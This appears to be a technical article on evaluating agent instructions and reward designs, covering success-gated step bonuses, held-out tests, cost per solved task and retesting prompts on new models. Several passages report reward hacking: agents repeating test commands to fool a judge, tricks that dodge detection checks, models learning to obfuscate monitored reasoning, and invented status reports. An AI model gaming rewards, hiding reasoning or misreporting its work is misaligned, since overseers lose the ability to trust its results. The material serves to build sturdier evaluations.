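*Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on training research agents, had already warned that models can learn to obfuscate reasoning that someone monitors. Google cites its own run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy helps anyone who checks an agent's reasoning for improper methods, because the reasoning is more informative when training hasn't rewarded or punished its contents.

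### Rewarding steps more safely

One way to prevent a busy failure from outscoring a success is to pay for steps only when the result is right:

R = success × (1 + bonus).

Every failed run now scores 0 and every solved run at least 1. The bonus should also have a limit. For example, an agent might earn 0.2 for running the full test suite after its last edit and nothing for running it again. Without a limit, the agent could raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps to successful runs. GRPO would strengthen that incentive on easy tasks, where every attempt succeeds and rewards differ only by the bonus.

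A penalty for calls is likewise safer if it applies only when the agent succeeds. With R = success × (1 − 0.01 × calls) and a maximum of 50 calls, a task solved in 25 calls scores 0.75 and giving up scores 0. The agent can raise its score by using fewer calls to solve a task, but not by abandoning a task it could have solved.

The disadvantage is that the agent learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails, since all the rewards are 0. AXPO partly addresses this by generating a few new attempts from partway through a failed run, which the agent can learn from if one succeeds. Choosing tasks that the agent sometimes solves also helps, as it does when comparing instructions.

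#### Checking what a step accomplished

When a judge looks for a particular pattern of work, an agent can pass by imitating that pattern. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes an agent that could earn a reward for repeatedly fixing and retrying its code, but could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times.

The paper adds a set of programs that detect known tricks, such as consecutive repeats and commands that do nothing. A step that matches a trick scores −1 and any other step scores 0, so the agent can't gain points by trying to satisfy the checks. The checks largely prevented the most common tricks, according to the paper, but they cover only known ones. An agent that changed a comment between test runs might avoid the check for consecutive repeats without fixing anything.

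A reward for diligence is more robust if it depends on what each step achieved. A retry could earn credit only if the agent changed the code and a previously failing test then passed. For a research agent, opening a source could count only if the source contains the figure that the report cites. The reward should still require the right result, since an agent can fix one fault and introduce another.

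#### Tracking results on other tasks

The rewarded measure can keep improving after the agent has stopped getting better. To detect this, a team needs to test each saved version of the model on tasks the agent never trains on, and check the results with a method that plays no part in the reward. These tests show whether the success rate rises along with the rewarded behaviour.

Dariani and colleagues first taught three models to imitate correct solutions, then trained them further with the F1 reward, which did not take the final answer into account.

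| Model | Match with reference calls (F1) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.5 → 95.8 | 65.5% → 68.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.4 → 95.7 | 65.5% → 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8 → 95.9 | 69.5% → 64.0% |

All three models became better at choosing tools, but Llama answered 11 fewer of the 200 questions correctly. Someone looking only at the F1 score would have had no reason to investigate this drop. It could be chance. If a fifth of Llama's answers changed between correct and incorrect, the 95% interval would run from about 12 percentage points worse to 1 point better.

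The held-out set should include tasks on which the rewarded step is useless, as searching was on Yang and colleagues' tagged mathematics problems. It should also include some tasks that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that access to search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. An agent trained to search more could therefore score higher on a test of only answerable questions while giving its users more invented answers.

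## Deciding whether to keep an instruction

Comparing an agent's runs with and without an instruction has four possible results. The table gives a starting point for deciding whether to keep the instruction in each case.

| Result | What to do | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither changed | Remove the instruction, or reword it if the agent ignored it | A log showing that the text reached the model, and runs on tasks where the agent skips the step unprompted |
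| Only the process changed | Remove it if the agent does more work, keep it if the agent does less | An interval for the success rate that excludes any difference large enough to reverse the choice |
| Only the outcome changed | Keep it if success rose, remove it if success fell | A second run of both arms, and a reading of the trajectories to find what changed |
| Both changed | Weigh the change in solved tasks against the change in cost | The cost of each extra solved task, and a search of the trajectories for leaked answers |

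The success rate is often too uncertain to show which row applies, so a non-significant result is not by itself a reason to delete the instruction. With the developer-written files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, success was 2.4 percentage points higher, which could be chance, and cost was up to 19% higher. If a run costs $0.50, such a file adds up to about $0.10. A true gain of 2.4 points would be worth that if a solved task is worth more than about $4, so a team could reasonably keep its file while it collects more runs.

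### Cost per solved task

The average number of tokens per run doesn't show how many tokens a team uses for each success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) therefore uses tokens per solved task, which is the total for all runs, including failures, divided by the number of solved tasks. The next table gives this figure for the experiment in which Chen and colleagues told two models to write tests and two others not to.

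| Model and instruction | Input tokens per solved task | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 338,000 → 369,000 | 34,200 → 41,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 898,000 → 876,000 | 15,000 → 14,900 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, write no tests | 1,054,000 → 560,000 | 23,500 → 13,900 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, write no tests | 1,062,000 → 735,000 | 86,900 → 77,000 |

GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks both with and without the instruction, so the instruction only increased the resources used per solved task. Banning new tests nearly halved Kimi's input tokens per solved task.

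The ban improves that average, but the team may solve fewer tasks with it. Without the ban, Kimi used 164 million more input tokens over the 500 tasks and solved 13 more of them. If the 13-task difference is real, each extra solved task took about 12.6 million input tokens, twelve times Kimi's average without the ban. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 11.6 million. The decision to keep the ban depends on these larger figures, because the team gets the other solved tasks either way.

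The average cost per solved task can mislead in the same way when costs are in dollars. Hu and colleagues compared four agent set-ups on 300 tasks. The cheapest cost $0.10 per run and solved 65.7% of tasks, or $0.16 per solved task. The most accurate cost $0.52 per run and solved 76.7%, or $0.68 per solved task. Switching from the cheapest to the most accurate raises the success rate by 11 percentage points and costs $0.42 more per run, so each extra solved task costs about $3.80. A team that values a solved task at $10 would gain by switching, even though its average cost per solved task would more than quadruple.

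Token counts are only a rough guide to cost. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) argues that cache prices and changes in the length of the run can cancel out the savings from using fewer tokens. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists a charge of 1.25 times the ordinary input price for text written to the cache, and a discount for text read from it. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) uses a sound method, pricing uncached input, cached input and output separately, counting reasoning tokens as output, and treating a timed-out run as a failure.

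### What a solved task is worth

An instruction that adds work is worth keeping if the extra success is worth more than the extra cost. One that saves work, such as the ban on tests given to Kimi, is worth keeping if it saves more than the value of any solved tasks it loses. The same trade-off applies when choosing an equivalence margin.

At hypothetical prices of $0.50 per million input tokens, averaged after caching, and $2.50 per million output tokens, the ban would save about $90 over 500 tasks. The table subtracts the value of the lost tasks from that saving, using Chen and colleagues' estimate for Kimi and both ends of its 95% interval.

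| Value of a solved task | Ban loses 32 tasks | Ban loses 13 tasks | Ban gains 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | +$26 | +$64 | +$102 |
| $5 | −$70 | +$25 | +$120 |
| $50 | −$1,510 | −$560 | +$390 |

Banning Kimi from writing tests breaks even when a solved task is worth about $7. At $2, the ban saves more than it loses across the whole interval for the change in success, so the team doesn't need to know whether the loss is real. At $50, the best estimate favours letting Kimi write tests, although the difference in success isn't significant.

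At $5, the choice is uncertain but hardly matters for 500 tasks, since the worst case in the table is a loss of $70. Chen and colleagues' 2,000 new runs cost about $1,600, so repeating them to settle the question would waste money. For a company that runs 100,000 such tasks a year, the same worst case is a loss of $14,000, and a larger test could easily be worthwhile.

The value of a solved task is how much more a success is worth than a failure. If failed runs are retried at higher effort and the retry usually works, a first-time success is worth little more than the cost of the retry. If a developer merges the work from a failed run because it looks finished, the difference can be far larger than the token bill. A team should estimate this value before it sees the results, as it should with the equivalence margin.

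### When the process is the goal

A team may write an instruction for reasons other than raising the success rate. It may want every change to follow the project's conventions, pass a security check, leave a record that reviewers can use, or stay easy to modify. Hidden tests usually measure none of these, so success on them shouldn't be the only outcome the team measures, but the team still needs to know whether it is getting what it wanted.

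| Goal | Measure that is too weak | Better outcome measure |
|---|---|---|
| Project conventions | Whether the agent read the conventions | Share of working changes that follow them |
| Security | Number of scans the agent ran | Share of deliberately planted flaws that remain in the finished code |
| Records for reviewers | Length of the closing report | Share of the report's claims that match a tool result |
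| Maintainability | Number of comments or tests | Success and cost of a later change to the same code |

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the first of these goals directly. Agents had to add a function to a small task-management web application. In one version, the existing code returned each task's ID as a number, and the researchers wanted the new code to return it as text. In the other, the existing code returned a plain data object, and the researchers wanted the new code to wrap it under the label "data". The hidden tests accepted either form, so a separate program classified which one the agent had chosen. A run counted as a success only if it passed the tests and used the requested form.

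Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with gpt-6-sol each attempted both versions 15 times under four conditions.

| Guidance in the task message | Working code in the requested form |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule that takes priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The rule changed the form of the code in almost every run, but 238 of 240 runs across all four conditions passed the hidden tests. Someone who looked only at those tests would have concluded that the rule had no effect.

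The rule also worked when it was in an instruction file. In a separate experiment, agents produced the requested form in all 60 runs with the rule in the task message, all 60 with it in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and none of the 60 without it. In four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript, a rule in the instruction file raised the count from 0 to 117 of 120.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that written rules are more reliable than examples. But their rule named the requested form and explicitly gave it priority over the existing code, while their example only showed the form. They did not test a rule without the stated priority, or an example with only a statement of priority added, so stating the priority may matter more than whether the form is described or shown. A team that wants new code to depart from old code should state explicitly that the new form takes priority.

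A rule probably adds much less when all the surrounding code already follows it. Agents used a form they would not normally choose in 359 of 360 runs when every existing file used it and the task message asked them to follow existing conventions without naming any. Rules matter more where the code is inconsistent. Agents adopted a given form 21% of the time when only one of the three most closely related files used it, 49% when two did, and 96% when all three did. In one case, moving the same two examples to different files changed adoption from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15.

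A program can recognise these conventions in a single small addition. The results don't show that agents will obey a vague rule such as "keep the code maintainable". They also don't show that returning IDs as text is worth the trouble, which is for the team to decide.

An instruction can also improve the agent's report without changing the code. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling the model to check each claim about its progress against a tool result before reporting it. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The company gives no figures, but invented reports are the right outcome to measure here, because the success rate could stay the same while reviewers received far more accurate reports.

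Sometimes the step itself is required, as when a contract obliges a company to scan every release. Running the scan is then an outcome, and an instruction is a poor way to guarantee it. In Claude Code, a developer can instead set up a "Stop hook", a script that runs the scan and prevents the agent from finishing until the scan passes. Anthropic warns that Claude Code overrides the hook after eight consecutive blocks, so a team that can't accept a missed scan should also require one before anyone merges the code.

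### Retesting when the model changes

Because a newer model may already take a step that its predecessor skipped, a test result applies only to the model in the test.

Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by over 80% for newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and saw "no measurable loss" in its coding tests, according to its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026). One old rule was to write no comments by default. The new prompt has an instruction to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented. Anthropic also moved its instructions on verification and code review into skills that the agent loads when needed, so some of the removed text still exists elsewhere.

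OpenAI reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests of GPT-5.6. They also cut total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" and advises developers to check them on their own tasks.

Anthropic and OpenAI can run far more tests than most of their customers, and their reports are a good reason to try a shorter prompt. But neither company gives confidence intervals or the number of tasks, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic's evaluations would have detected a 2-point loss. OpenAI also doesn't describe what else differed between its configurations.

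Average scores are especially weak evidence about rules that prevent rare accidents. Anthropic says it originally needed strong guidance to avoid worst cases such as deleted files. If an agent without such a rule wrongly deletes a file once in 1,000 runs, a 500-run test has a 61% chance of including no wrongful deletions. The rule should stay until a test designed to provoke the accident shows that the model no longer needs it. A permission setting that blocks the deletion is even safer.

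#### Advice that differs between models

Whether to keep an instruction can depend on the model, as Anthropic's current advice about checking shows. *Prompting best practices* still recommends asking Claude to verify its answer before finishing, and calls this a reliable way to catch errors. But *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to delete such instructions for that model, because it already checks its work and removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality". For long runs with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic recommends explicit instructions to check the work at regular intervals.

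OpenAI has also begun to limit testing. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* favours short prompts that describe the desired result over long ones that prescribe the process. *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra may run broader tests than a small change needs, and suggests telling it to repeat tests only when there is a reason. The sample prompt in *Using GPT-6.2* tells the model to skip new tests unless the user or repository requires them or they would catch a specific fault that existing tests would miss. The prompt still asks the model to check that it has completed the whole request.

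Apart from OpenAI's ranges for GPT-5.6, these recommendations include no figures. They are useful as suggestions for what to test, and Anthropic tells developers to test advice about one model before applying it to another.

A new model can also start obeying an instruction that its predecessor ignored. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to instructions in skills and files such as AGENTS.md, and strongly recommends reviewing both. Claude Opus 5 may take "only report high-severity issues" literally in a code review and leave out real faults. An instruction that once changed nothing can become harmful, which is a good reason to delete ineffective ones.

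#### Testing by removal

The direct way to retest an instruction is to run the new model on the same tasks twice, once with the current file and once with the instruction removed. OpenAI suggests removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, then rerunning the same evaluations.

Removing one group at a time has two weaknesses. If two lines both make the agent run the tests, removing either may change nothing, while removing both lowers the success rate. Small losses can also add up. A team that accepts ten removals, each with a possible loss of up to 2 points, could lose up to 20 points. It should therefore compare the final file with the original, not only with the previous version.

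Testing every line separately also takes a lot of work, since showing that one removal lowers the score by less than 2 points can take over 2,000 tasks. A team can reduce the testing by starting with a file that keeps only facts the agent can't look up, required conventions and protections against rare accidents. If the agent does as well with this file as with the full one, within the margin the team has chosen, the team can adopt it. If the agent does worse, the team can restore the groups of instructions most relevant to the new failures and test the result on fresh tasks.

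A shorter file won't necessarily be cheaper to use. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* reports no savings from cutting the text. This agrees with the results of Gloaguen and colleagues, where the work a file required affected cost more than its length did.

Retesting is easier if the team records why it added each instruction. A note such as "added in March after the agent edited generated files" identifies a task to rerun with the next model. Without a note, nobody knows which failure to look for, and people tend to keep the instruction in case it matters.

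### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a claim that an instruction works, or that it doesn't:

- the exact wording, where the agent received it, and what the other arm contained
- the model, harness release and effort setting
- how the team chose the tasks, and how many runs each had in each arm
- the result of the manipulation check
- the success rate in each arm, the number of tasks gained and lost, and the 95% interval for the difference
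- the equivalence margin, and whether the team set it in advance
- the cost per run and per solved task, including failed runs
- any excluded runs and changes to the plan.

A null result should report the change in behaviour, the size of the uncertainty and any flaw in the comparison. "Writing tests has no effect" would be wrong for GPT-5.2, because the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of almost 3 points. An honest version would read:

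When told to write a test file, GPT-5.2 did so in 95.6% of runs, compared with 2.4% without the instruction, and used 20% more output tokens. We detected no change in success. GPT-5.2 solved 359 of 500 tasks in each arm, including 27 that it solved only with the instruction and 27 that it solved only without it (difference 0 points, 95% interval −2.8 to +2.8). Each arm had only one run per task, and the baseline came from earlier public runs.
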